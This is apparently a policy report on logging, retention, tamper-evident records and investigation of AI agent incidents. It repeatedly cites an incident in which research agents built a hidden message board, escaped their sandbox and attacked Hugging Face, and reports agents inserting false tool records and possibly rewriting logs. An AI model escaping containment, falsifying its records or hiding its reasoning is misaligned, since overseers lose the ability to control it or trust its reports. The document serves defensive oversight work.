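A preservation order cannot recover a transcript that nobody kept. If lawmakers follow GovAI's advice and specify which data developers must preserve, they will have to do so before anyone knows which run will matter. The natural unit to record is one agent run, and the record should let an outsider reconstruct that run without relying on what the company's staff remember.

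Standards bodies are making slow progress on logging. Smith (2026) reported in June, in *Two standards, one architecture*, that an international standard on AI system logging had reached its final draft and that its European counterpart was at an earlier stage. Under the European draft, providers use risk management to identify which events to log, according to VDE, a German engineering association. That seems to leave providers some discretion, but an investigator needs a fixed minimum set of logged events.

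### A minimum record for one run

Ezell and colleagues list most of what developers should keep for investigators. Newer designs also record permissions and links between agents. The table combines them and matches each field to the attribution question it helps answer.

| Field | What to keep | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and weight hash | The version label, and a fingerprint computed from the weights actually loaded | Which model was running |
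| System prompt | The full text, with the version of the scaffolding | What instructions the agent had |
| Inputs | The exact text the model received at each step, including emails, web pages and tool results | What instructions it had, and whether anything was planted or missing |
| Outputs and reasoning | The raw text, not a summary | Why it acted |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, random seed, and the type and number of chips | Why it acted, by making reruns possible |
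| Tool calls and results | The command, the address it went to, and the reply or error | Which machine acted, and what it did |
| Time of each action | One clock for all systems | Which machine acted, and which event came first |
| Permissions | What the agent could do at that moment, and who allowed it | Whether the act broke a restriction |
| Responsible account | The account, plus a separate identifier for the run | Which account acted |
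| Links to other agents | Who asked whom to do what, and with what authority | Whose instructions the agent was following |
| Monitor alerts | The alert, who saw it and what they decided | Why nobody stopped the agent |

If the inputs field had recorded the exact text the model received, the freight broker could have seen immediately whether the scaffolding had cut off the supplier's request to delete the password. Ezell and colleagues also propose logging what goes into and out of each part of the scaffolding, which would show where any cut happened.

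Permissions can change after an incident, so checking the settings later may mislead investigators. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends recording the chain of delegated authority as it stood when the agent made each call.

Tool calls should be recorded twice, with one record outside the agent's control. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a design in which three separate programs capture the agent's tool traffic, typed commands and file changes. After the run, another program compares these records with the agent's own account. OpenAI's agents put false tool records in about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined, so a second record would have been valuable.

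The main disagreement is over whether to log an agent's reasoning. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposed logging design, deliberately leaves it out on the grounds that reasoning varies between providers and model versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) instead asks developers to log reasoning, including the plans an agent rejected.

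The objections are good reasons not to require customers to keep the model's reasoning. They are weaker reasons to exempt the provider, which already generates the text and needs nobody's permission to store its own model's output. METR's findings about motive depended on the raw reasoning.

Links between agents are easy to record when a developer has set up the team. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample log entry for one agent's request to another, listing both agents' identities, the parent task, the authority granted and the outcome. The Singapore document makes whoever runs the coordinating software responsible for keeping these records coherent. But OpenAI's agents built their own message board, and no coordinating software existed to log it. Developers also need to record what agents write to any service they share, and to give each agent a different login. OpenAI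 had given many of its research agents the same login for the service they turned into a message board, so the login alone could show an investigator only that one of those agents had done something, not which one.

### Training, tests and internal use

According to OpenAI, the history of the Hugging Face attack goes back to 8 May, when an agent in a training run could not open the Google Drive links it needed to complete a spreadsheet. It tried to break out through the shared service and accidentally left a file there. On 12 May another agent, missing a protein database file, left a note on purpose: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By 26 May agents had reached the internet, partly by using information from such notes.

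OpenAI trained its internal research model while the message board and the internet access existed. Training records from May therefore contain some of the best evidence about why that model behaved as it did in July. A duty to log only public products would not have covered those records, the July evaluation, or the unreleased model that carried out most of the attack.

Internal use matters for the same reason. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. During those weeks, only Anthropic's staff could cause an incident with the model or notice one.

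Training produces an enormous amount of text, most of which investigators will probably never need. Developers could keep complete records of every training run in which agents have tools or a network connection, and a random sample of the rest, which would still let an investigator estimate how often a behaviour appeared. Keeping training records raises fewer privacy problems than keeping customers' conversations, although training tasks can contain personal data.

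### Matching a victim's logs to a provider's

A victim's server log and a provider's inference log record two sides of the same event, but they usually have nothing in common that would connect them. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system (roughly one chat session or agent run) its own identifier, much as each aircraft has a tail number. The identifier can include or link to details such as the company running the agent, earlier incidents, and the agent that created this instance.

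Existing identifiers are too coarse to show which AI agent took an action. One customer account may run thousands of agents, and an access token usually identifies a user or device on a single service. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that an IP address may not reliably identify an agent instance either.

With an identifier, the freight broker's supplier could have traced the theft of its price list in three steps:

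1. The software running the broker's agent attaches a signed identifier to each request it sends.
2. The supplier's server stores the identifier with the time and the request.
3. The supplier sends the identifier to the provider, which finds the run and preserves its records.

In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan and colleagues describe identifiers that connect an action to the agent's user, developer and deployer. They suggest that only government authorities might see a user's identity, so the supplier would not need to learn the customer's name.

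Providers already do much of the recording needed on their side. Ansari (2026) found in *Beyond Training* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all identify the account behind a request and keep traceable logs. Ansari rates these measures favourably, but assumes that the company cooperates and that the user has at most medium skill.

Chan and colleagues warn that an attacker could also alter an identifier in transit, forge one in a provider's name, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Encryption and digital signatures protect fairly well against the first two. The third is more troublesome because it could implicate an innocent customer, so the provider should check that its own log contains the request the victim saw.

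An identifier would have helped Hugging Face, whose staff did not know whether the attacker was running a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one. The link to OpenAI emerged only when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that it had already done so, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. A week later, Hugging Face's chief executive was still publicly asking OpenAI for the agents' traces, as Ticong (2026) reported in *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute*.

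Yet the attacking agents would probably not have carried an identifier. They reached the internet through a flaw in the shared service, and at one point sent requests through an outside website that takes screenshots. Identifiers work best for agents that stay on their normal route, including ones that make mistakes or obey a planted command. A missing identifier proves little, especially since Chan and colleagues would still let agents without identifiers use online services.

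When an agent escapes, the provider has to search its own records. If its tool records include the address and time of every action, it can search the addresses for the victim's servers. OpenAI's transcripts lacked the times, but the addresses alone might have been enough. If OpenAI had searched for Hugging Face's servers on the day Hugging Face announced the intrusion, it could have saved four days.

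### How much storage would this take?

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer's models process ten trillion tokens a day and each token takes 4 bytes to store. The text would fill 40 terabytes a day, or about 7,300 terabytes over six months, before compression.

If disk storage costs $30 per terabyte, three copies would cost about $660,000, plus machines, electricity and staff. A company that can process ten trillion tokens a day can afford that. Screenshots and copies of disks would add to the total, perhaps substantially. But an agent's input at each step mostly repeats its input at the previous step, and a log can save space by storing the repeated text once.

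By the same arithmetic, the Hugging Face records would take up little space. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens long. If they averaged ten million tokens each, they would take up 52 gigabytes in total, which fits on a memory stick.

Saving the model's activations, the numbers it computes on its way to each token, takes far more storage than saving the text. If a model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 numbers of 2 bytes for every token, that comes to 2 megabytes a token, 500,000 times as much as the text. One copy of six months of activations would need about $110 billion of disks at the same price.

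The practical approach is to keep the inputs, outputs, settings and weights, and to recompute the activations for the few runs that matter. An investigator can feed the recorded text back through the model without generating new text. Since the model processes the same tokens in the same order, its activations should be very nearly the same as in the original run.

### Why a rerun may not match

Rerunning the model from the same starting point is less predictable. A model produces a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one partly at random. The temperature setting controls how often it picks an unlikely token, and the seed fixes the random numbers. Two runs often differ even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token and the results should be identical.

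Part of the reason is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the other 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds up to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they do billions of such sums, and a tiny difference can decide which of two close candidates scores higher.

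According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a server handles several customers' requests together in a batch, and a different batch size can change the order in which it adds numbers. An agent's reply may therefore depend on how many other customers were using the service at that moment.

Whether a model's output can be reproduced can also depend on the hardware and batch size. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. Larger batches gave more reproducible outputs. Using more chips generally reduced reproducibility on one type of chip and had no consistent effect on the other.

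Engineers can remove much of this variation. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes systems that add numbers in a fixed order and give identical outputs on repeated runs, however requests are batched. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that a model's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic, gave identical results on three types of chip. An investigator's work would be much easier if the developer had used such methods during the original run.

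Reproducing the model's arithmetic does not restore the outside systems the agent used, though. By the time of the rerun, a website may have changed and the supplier may have reset its password. Investigators can play the recorded tool results back to the model, but only until the agent issues a command it did not issue the first time. After that they need an imitation of the original systems. An inexact rerun is tolerable for testing a cause, because the evidence comes from the rate of misbehaviour over many reruns.

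### What developers keep now

The main providers usually delete customers' prompts and responses within one to three months. OpenAI keeps its API's abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* also gives 30 days for the API. According to Ansari, Google's Vertex AI service kept abuse-monitoring data for 90 days in May 2026, or 60 days for certain powerful models.

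OpenAI and Anthropic also offer zero-retention contracts to approved customers. Anthropic promises in *API and data retention* not to store these customers' prompts or responses after returning an answer, except when the law requires it or the content is flagged.

| Service | Usual period | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Approved customers can exclude their content |
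| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | Zero retention by contract; up to 2 years for flagged sessions |
| Anthropic's most capable models | At least 30 days | Temporary zero retention for some business customers |
| Agents that Anthropic hosts | Until the customer deletes the transcript | Customers who host the agents themselves store the transcripts |
| Google Vertex AI, May 2026 | 90 days | 60 days for designated models |

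These periods apply to customers' data, not to the developers' own training and tests, where the Hugging Face attack began.

In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention as standard for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, as when an attacker keeps rewording a request until one version gets past the safeguards. Business customers objected so strongly to such rules that both companies are now building alternatives. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a scheme that lets customers keep the retained data in their own cloud storage.

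OpenAI chose to keep zero retention, though it concedes in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that checks on single interactions can miss a risk that develops over a long task, such as an agent that carries on after being told to stop. Its answer is to have software look for patterns across interactions while the content stays with the customer, or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys the customer controls. OpenAI's staff would see only the type of activity and its severity.

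This design protects privacy but makes an investigator's job harder, because the customer is a possible suspect and also decides whether anyone can read the record. An order to OpenAI would yield little more than the alert. A zero-retention contract should therefore require the customer to keep the record, at least for agents that can act on other people's systems.

### How long should records last?

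Keeping logs for 30 days would have covered the attack on Hugging Face itself, because OpenAI made the connection a week after the attack ended. It would not have covered the first signs, because the agent's failed spreadsheet task was 73 days old by 20 July and its log would have been deleted six weeks earlier. OpenAI had evidently kept enough to describe what happened in May, but no rule required it to. Keeping logs for six months, the minimum for high-risk systems under the EU's delayed rules, would have been enough.

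Privacy is a stronger argument against keeping records for six months than cost, which matters little for text. People tell AI systems about their health, their employers and their marriages. Others also seek stored records for purposes unrelated to safety. The newspapers suing OpenAI, for example, obtained 20 million conversations that had nothing to do with any AI incident. A law that requires longer retention for safety should ban any other use of the extra records.

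Keeping agent transcripts longer gives a thief more to steal, and a breach could be worse than a lawsuit. The transcripts contain customers' documents and sometimes working passwords, and the Hugging Face transcripts include detailed instructions for breaking into a company.

These risks differ greatly between records, so retention periods should too. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer when agents make purchases, help with financial decisions or use sensitive accounts. The period for ordinary chats could stay at 30 days. Developers could keep logs of agents that act on outside systems for six months, and logs of their own training and test runs for a year, since those runs involve few customers. Weights, prompts and software versions contain little personal data, so developers could keep them for years after retiring a model. Anthropic already does something similar with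 flagged sessions, keeping the text for up to two years and its classifiers' scores for up to seven.

Sealed storage would reduce the remaining danger. After the first 30 days, the provider would encrypt the content and give up its ability to read it alone. Opening a record would take two keys, one from the provider or customer and one from a court or the investigating body. There would be a backup in case a suspect loses their key. The account, time and destination of each action could stay searchable, so that a victim's report would still lead to the right record. Those details reveal who used an agent and when, so the provider should restrict who can search them.

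## How can logs be made tamper-evident, and what does that leave unproved?

Sealed storage controls who can read a record, but an investigator also needs to know whether anyone has changed it. A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable, even if it cannot prevent them. Three parties might change the record of an AI incident:

- An outside intruder may erase the traces of a break-in.
- The company that runs the system may want to avoid blame, and its staff already have the passwords to the log.
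- The AI system may hide what it did. OpenAI's agents, for example, had administrator access to the system behind their message board.

### Linking each record to the one before

A common hash function, SHA-256, turns data of any length into a 32-byte fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint.

In a hash chain, each record's hash also covers the previous hash:

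hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is record number i, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end.

Suppose the freight broker's agent logs four actions, each with a two-digit code. To keep the arithmetic short, we use a toy hash instead of SHA-256. Starting from a hash of 0, we multiply the previous hash by 10, add the code, and keep the remainder after dividing by 97. Later, someone changes the second record from "logged in to supplier" (54) to "asked a human" (33).

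| Record | Original code | Original hash | Code after the change | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opened email thread | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| 2. Logged in to supplier | 54 | 70 | 33 | 49 |
| 3. Copied price list | 38 | 59 | 38 | 43 |
| 4. Closed an invoice | 12 | 20 | 12 | 54 |

Nobody changed records 3 and 4, but their hashes no longer match the originals. With the toy hash, a forger could adjust another record until the last hash was 20 again, but this is infeasible with SHA-256.

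*aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, also includes a sequence number in each hash, so a check can tell a missing record from an edited one. The idea of chaining comes from Haber and Stornetta's *How to time-stamp a digital document* (1991), which is about proving when a document existed. Linking each timestamp to the previous one makes backdating hard even for the service that issues the timestamps.

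### Proving that one record belongs to the log

A hash chain is awkward for checking a single record. The investigator needs every later record to recompute the latest hash, and in a provider's log most of those belong to other customers.

A Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle devised in the late 1970s, avoids this problem. The software hashes every record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the process until a single hash, called the root, remains:

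parent = H(left ‖ right)

In a log of eight records, proving that record 3 is included takes three hashes: the hash of record 4, the hash covering records 1 and 2, and the hash covering records 5 to 8. The investigator hashes record 3, combines the result with each of these in turn, and compares the final hash with the root. Each additional hash in the proof doubles the number of records the tree can hold. A proof for a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) records therefore needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

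With such a tree, OpenAI could have given Hugging Face the records of the attack on its servers and proved that they came from the full log, without revealing any other record. In 2009, Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach showed how to use trees for logs that keep growing and prove that today's log still contains all of yesterday's. According to *Right to History* (2026), a proof using their method takes only 3 KB for a log of 80 million events.

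### Why outsiders must hold the latest hash

Neither structure helps if one party controls the whole log. Whoever changed the broker's second record can also overwrite the later hashes, and the resulting chain, 21, 49, 43, 54, is consistent. Only someone who already knows that the last hash used to be 20 can detect the change. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log inside the operator's own systems still requires trusting the operator.

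The company therefore has to deposit its latest hash regularly with people it doesn't control. This reveals almost nothing about the records, because nobody can work back to them from the hash. Storing one SHA-256 hash an hour takes only about 280 KB a year.

The best precedent is Certificate Transparency, which protects the certificates that let a browser confirm it has reached the real website. A careless or hacked issuer can give a certificate to an impostor, so issuers submit their certificates to public logs built as Merkle trees. The current version is *RFC 9162*, from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards.

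A log gives the issuer a signed timestamp, which is in effect a promise by the log's operator to include the certificate. Anyone who has seen the timestamp can later demand proof that the certificate was included. IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021) explains that if the operator cannot provide this proof, that is evidence that something went wrong. Outsiders can also compare the roots they have received, which would expose a log that showed different versions to different people. Certificate Transparency now covers billions of certificates.

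The comparison with AI logs is imperfect because a website's owner can recognise a certificate it never requested, but nobody outside an AI company knows what its agent logs ought to contain. Outside witnesses can confirm that a log has not changed since the company submitted the hash, but not that it was accurate at the time.

How often the company lodges a hash also matters, because it can still rewrite anything the last hash does not cover. If OpenAI had logged its agents' messages as they arrived and lodged an hourly hash of that log, METR could have checked all but the last hour of messages for alterations.

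### Timestamps, locked storage, disposable keys and secure chips

Investigators can use a hash lodged with witnesses to detect a change to a log, but not to recover the original. If a company deletes its log, the witnesses have only a 32-byte hash, which proves that something is missing. Investigators therefore need the records to be protected as well as the hashes.

To create a **trusted timestamp**, an outside service signs a hash of the log together with the current time, usually in the RFC 3161 format. The signature proves that the log existed by then, so a company cannot write a favorable log after being sued and backdate it.

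Some cloud services offer **write-once storage**, which prevents a file from being overwritten or deleted before a set date. This can preserve the whole log, but it requires trusting whoever controls the storage account.

**Keys that the system replaces and erases.** Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey described this method in 1999, and *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for sealing the records of agent runs, credits them with protecting entries made before a break-in. In simplified form, the logging program uses a secret key kᵢ to compute a tag for record i. It then derives the next key and erases the old one:

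kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ)

An outsider who holds the first key can recompute all the others and check every tag. An intruder who breaks in at record 500 finds only key 500 and cannot reverse the hash to get key 499, so they can forge new records but cannot alter the first 499 without detection.

Secure hardware can show whether someone replaced the approved logging program. As the software loads, a chip computes a hash of it and signs the hash with a key that only the chip holds, a process called attestation. An investigator can then compare the signed hash with the approved program's hash. Attestation does not show that the approved program worked well or that it received true information.

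| Defence | Outside intruder | The company | The AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain or tree that only the company holds | Catches partial edits, but not a full rewrite | Almost useless | Catches partial edits, but not a full rewrite |
| Latest hash lodged with outsiders | Exposes changes to anything the hash covers | Exposes changes to anything the hash covers | Exposes changes to anything the hash covers |
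| Write-once storage | Works unless the intruder controls the account | Works only if an outsider controls the account | Works unless the agent controls the account |
| Keys replaced and erased | Protects records from before the break-in | Little use, because the company could have kept the first key | Protects records from before the agent took control |
| Secure hardware | Reveals a replaced logging program | Reveals it unless the company can defeat the chip | Reveals a replaced logging program |

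The company is the hardest of the three to guard against. Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI models in use, including attestation, and found none adequate against an operator with the resources of a state. An ordinary company has fewer resources, but it has physical possession of the machines.

A tamper-evident log also has to allow for erasure, because privacy law may require a company to erase someone's data. The chain in *aiAuthZ* covers a hash of the private text, not the text, so the company can erase the text, record the erasure, and leave the chain intact. An investigator would then know that the text had existed and when the company erased it, but not what it contained, so a preservation order has to suspend this kind of erasure too.

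### Checking the log against the model

A log may name the wrong model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a test of 31 commercial services that offered Llama, a family of downloadable models from Meta. Eleven of them produced outputs that were statistically incompatible with the published weights. Some providers may have used compressed versions, which are cheaper to run.

Investigators can tie a log to a particular set of weights in four steps:

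1. Before using a model, the developer publishes a hash of its weights.
2. For every request, the log keeps the exact input and output, the settings and the random seed, and the developer lodges a hash that covers them.
3. Someone selects a sample of the outputs at random.
4. A machine that the investigators trust loads the weights, confirms that their hash matches, and recomputes the selected outputs.

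The developer must not know in advance which outputs the sample will contain. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026), a design for sharing AI computing among strangers, solves this with a public random number ρ that appears only after the deadline for logging. A check selects the logged receipt R if

int(H(tag ‖ H(R) ‖ ρ)) / 2²⁵⁶ < p

The left side turns a hash into a number between 0 and 1 that nobody can predict or influence, so p is the share of outputs the check selects. The tag is a fixed label. If p is 1% and the developer served the wrong model 300 times, the chance that the sample misses all 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. But if the developer falsified only one output, the sample misses it 99% of the time.

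Random sampling is therefore a poor way to check a single incident, though it works well for routine checks on a provider. After an incident, investigators should recompute every output that matters. This should be practical, because a model can check existing text much faster than it can write new text. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, put the difference at 3 to 10 times. They propose running the checks on a separate server with its own hardware and software, so that someone who compromises the main server does not also control the checks.

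### How well recomputation works

Recomputed outputs often differ slightly from the originals because of rounding. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, replayed honest outputs from four models. Only 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens differed, but 41% to 87% of complete responses contained at least one difference. An investigator who required an exact match would therefore accuse many honest companies.

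Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, use the seed to separate rounding from tampering. The model gives every possible next token a score ℓ. The software adds a random number g, scaled by the temperature T, and picks the token with the highest total:

z = ℓ + T·g

With the logged seed, the investigator can compute the same totals and measure how far the logged token falls below the token with the highest total. If "invoice" totals 5.20, "receipt" totals 5.19 and the log contains "receipt", rounding could easily explain the gap of 0.01. If the log instead contains "refund", which totals 2.10, rounding is a very poor explanation.

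In tests on three models, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method needed only 300 tokens to detect a model compressed to 4-bit numbers, with a score above 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Subtler changes took thousands of tokens. For one model, the smallest changes could not be distinguished from noise when the test pooled results from different types of chip, but they became detectable again when the investigator's chips and software matched the provider's, which is another reason to log the hardware.

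Repeated checks risk false alarms because even an honest server will eventually look odd. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues designed a monitor that accumulates evidence across responses and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, as long as conditions stay the same as during calibration. In their tests, it raised no alarms on honest traffic, while a simpler rule that raised an alarm at the first sufficiently odd token flagged at least 98% of honest streams. The new monitor missed some of the subtler tampering. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters (weights), so error rates could differ for leading models, which are much larger.

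Other methods make a different trade between cost and certainty:

| Method | Result | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputing outputs with the logged seed | Detects a 4-bit model within 300 tokens | Needs the weights, the seed and similar hardware |
| Comparing compressed internal activations | Detects a 4-bit model within 2 tokens | The provider must save extra data; does not prove that the model wrote the text |
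| Full cryptographic proof | Strongest guarantee, and the checker need not rerun the model | About 41 days for 2,000 tokens from a 13-billion-parameter model |
| Cryptographic proof of sampled layers | Worked on models of up to 70 billion parameters | 95 to 99 seconds for very short texts on a 1.1-billion-parameter model |

Karvonen and colleagues cite the 41-day estimate, which consists of 23 days to commit to the computation and 18 to prove it. The last row comes from *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), whose method is much faster but has to convert the model into a simpler number format first. The proof covers only the converted model, so it cannot show that the original behaves the same way.

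Spot checks can also cover training. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method in which the provider saves hashes at intervals during fine-tuning and secure hardware recomputes selected stretches. The method detected a substituted model in about 80% to 98% of trials, depending on the settings.

For incident investigations, recomputing outputs from the seed seems the most useful of these methods, because it tests the text itself. If a company rewrote part of an agent's chain of thought to make it look innocent, most of the new words would differ from those the seed selects. A long rewrite should therefore stand out, though a single changed word might pass as noise. The method also requires the company to commit to the seed before the run.

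More seriously, recomputation can't show whether the model's input was true. It checks only what the model wrote in response to that input. If the scaffolding reported a failed test to the model as passed, the logged reply would still match the recomputed one.

### False entries under a valid seal

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence, in *Hearsay*, that a sound hash chain can protect a false record. They gave a coding agent's scaffolding a hash chain over its own log, then made the scaffolding log falsely. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

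Reading logs carefully does not reliably reveal tampering. When the researchers altered 115 other records in one place each, human readers detected 37% of the changes by majority vote. One of three AI readers detected 85% but also flagged 42% of the unaltered records. The other two detected about half of the changes.

False entries matter most for attribution when they concern a human's role. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a constructed example in which a law firm requires a person to approve every email with an attachment that its agent sends outside the firm. For one email to a press address, the agent's log shows that a named user clicked to confirm, but the separate server that issues approvals has no approval for it. The log shows only that the agent's interface recorded a confirmation under the user's account. An investigator who accepted it as proof of human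 direction would be relying on a record produced by the system under investigation.

### Events that nobody logged

Zhao also proves that sealing a log cannot show that it is complete. An agent might send two emails with approval and log both. If it also sent a third without approval and didn't log it, the log would be identical, including its signatures and hashes. Any test based only on the log must therefore give the same result in both cases, so it cannot establish that every email had approval.

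*Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly does not aim to log every event. It guarantees only that any change to the events that reach it can be detected.

Omissions can also happen without bad intent. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, rejects a reply in which the model requests several tools at once. It then prompts the model for a single request and keeps neither the original reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records looked complete but lacked tool requests that the model had made.

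### Reasoning that misleads

Even a perfect log of a model's chain of thought records only what the model wrote. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. A tamper-evident log can establish that an agent wrote "the supplier has shared this login with us" before it logged in, and that the broker didn't edit the log later. Investigators still need the reruns to test whether the agent acted on that belief.

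### METR's argument about recording systems

Rein (2026), writing for METR in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, argues for treating an AI system under investigation as a potential adversary. This means treating its transcripts, reasoning and actions as untrusted input, and the systems that record and display them as security-critical infrastructure.

Rein concedes that current AI systems seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence. The false tool records that METR found in OpenAI's transcripts are an example. Rein's argument is mainly about what happens as models improve, and it seems right to build the defences first, because an investigator who learns only afterwards that agents could rewrite their logs cannot tell which logs to trust.

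In practice, a company would have to protect its logging system about as carefully as its model weights. The agent and the logging program should run under separate accounts, and nothing the agent can reach should be able to stop or edit the recording. Rein also includes the systems that display records. Investigators read transcripts through software, often with an AI model's help, so an accurate log is of little use if the software or the model misrepresents it.

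### A second record from someone else

A second record of the same events, not written by the suspect, can expose both false entries and omissions. Dai and colleagues tested this by placing a logging program between the scaffolding and the model, and another on the computer where the agent worked, to record which processes started and which files changed. They then compared this ledger with the agent's own log, treating events found only in the ledger as omissions and entries found only in the agent's log as inventions.

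On 84 new runs, with the rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations. The check for invented text raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. When the scaffolding sent both the model and the log a false report that a failed test had passed, the ledger of model traffic contained the false report too. The record of processes showed that the report was false in all 11 runs where this happened. The ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the agents' logs, though the researchers think 1.08 times would be enough.

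These were short coding tasks of at most seven minutes, in an environment that gave the agent no way around the logging. OpenAI's agents found a way out of theirs. Several independent records would make such an escape much harder to miss:

- Network records show which addresses an agent contacted, when, and how much data it moved, though encryption usually hides the content.
- A host's records show which machines were running and what programs they started.
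- A victim's server log shows what arrived, and the attacker rarely controls all of it.
- A model provider's copy of each exchange can confirm or contradict a customer's log. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of 708 exchanges and found that every one matched their ledger exactly.

A second record may reveal a gap without explaining it. In another part of Zhao's example, the firm's mail server shows four emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log shows three. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Investigators can only report the sender as unknown until another record identifies it.

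Disproving a claim this way is also much easier than confirming it. One unlogged email disproves the claim that the agent logged everything, but confirming that claim requires an outside record that no email could have bypassed.

If the company is a suspect, the second record has to come from outside it. When a developer tests its own model on its own machines, the victim may have the only independent record, as Hugging Face did. If an attempted break-in left no trace on anyone's server, there would be no outside record. For risky tests, a developer could have an outside firm record outgoing network traffic, or at least deposit hourly hashes of its own network logs with an outside party.

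### What is in use

Certificate Transparency, trusted timestamps and write-once storage have worked at scale for years, but companies have hardly applied them to agents. Dai and colleagues examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build scaffolding. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept their own append-only logs, one with a checksum, and the other thirteen kept nothing of the kind. The closest released product they cite is Dapr, a toolkit for running software across many machines. In June 2026 Dapr added tamper detection for its workflow histories, but the feature is off by default.

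The designs written specifically for agents, such as *Agent Flight Recorder*, *NovaFabric* and *aiAuthZ*, appear to be research systems so far. An IETF working group's draft on agent identity requires tamper-evident audit records, but a draft creates no legal duty. Zhao notes that the draft's minimum list of fields includes the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient of an email, which an investigator would need to match the record with another party's log.

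In *Fixed-Key Typed Audit Programs for Reinterpretation-Resistant, Post-Seal Claim-Local Auditing* (2026), sealing the record of one agent run added 16.9% to storage, and checking the seal took about half a millisecond, compared with 17 seconds to rerun the task. Overheads this small do not explain why companies have been slow to seal their logs. A more likely reason is that nobody has required it, and a company that can quietly change its own logs has little reason to volunteer.

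## What kind of body would be believed?

Someone still has to interpret a sealed log, and others have to accept the interpretation. METR and OpenAI both worked from transcripts of the Hugging Face attack, yet they gave different accounts of the agents' goals. Readers who cannot see the transcripts have to choose between the accounts partly by which organization was freer to be candid.

*Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reported on a letter from the autumn of 2026 in which more than 100 AI experts asked for more independent oversight of the leading companies. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (Reuters, 2026) covered a second appeal in October. Enforcing standards is a different job from finding out why an incident happened, so the two may need different bodies.

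### Five designs

The table compares the main options for an investigating body. Where nobody has set up that kind of body for AI, the entries are based on the closest precedent.

| Design | Powers | Speed | Expertise | Secrets | Who could put pressure on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory board | Can compel evidence if the law grants subpoenas | Slow: 20 months for Tempe | Has to hire or borrow it | Can hold confidential records under legal rules | The president and Congress |
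| Unit inside a regulator | The regulator's own | Can start at once, but competes with other work | Shares the regulator's technical staff | Same as a board | The regulator, which may have made mistakes of its own |
| Evaluators embedded in a laboratory | Whatever the contract allows | Fastest, because they are already inside | High, including knowledge of the company's systems | The developer controls what leaves the building | The developer, and colleagues they see every day |
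| Invited nonprofit | Whatever the invitation allows | Four weeks for Hugging Face | High, but very few people | The developer can redact | The developer, which may not invite them again |
| International body | Whatever states agree to | Slow: two years for a chemical attack in Syria | Can recruit from many countries | Hard, because states guard their companies' secrets | Member states |

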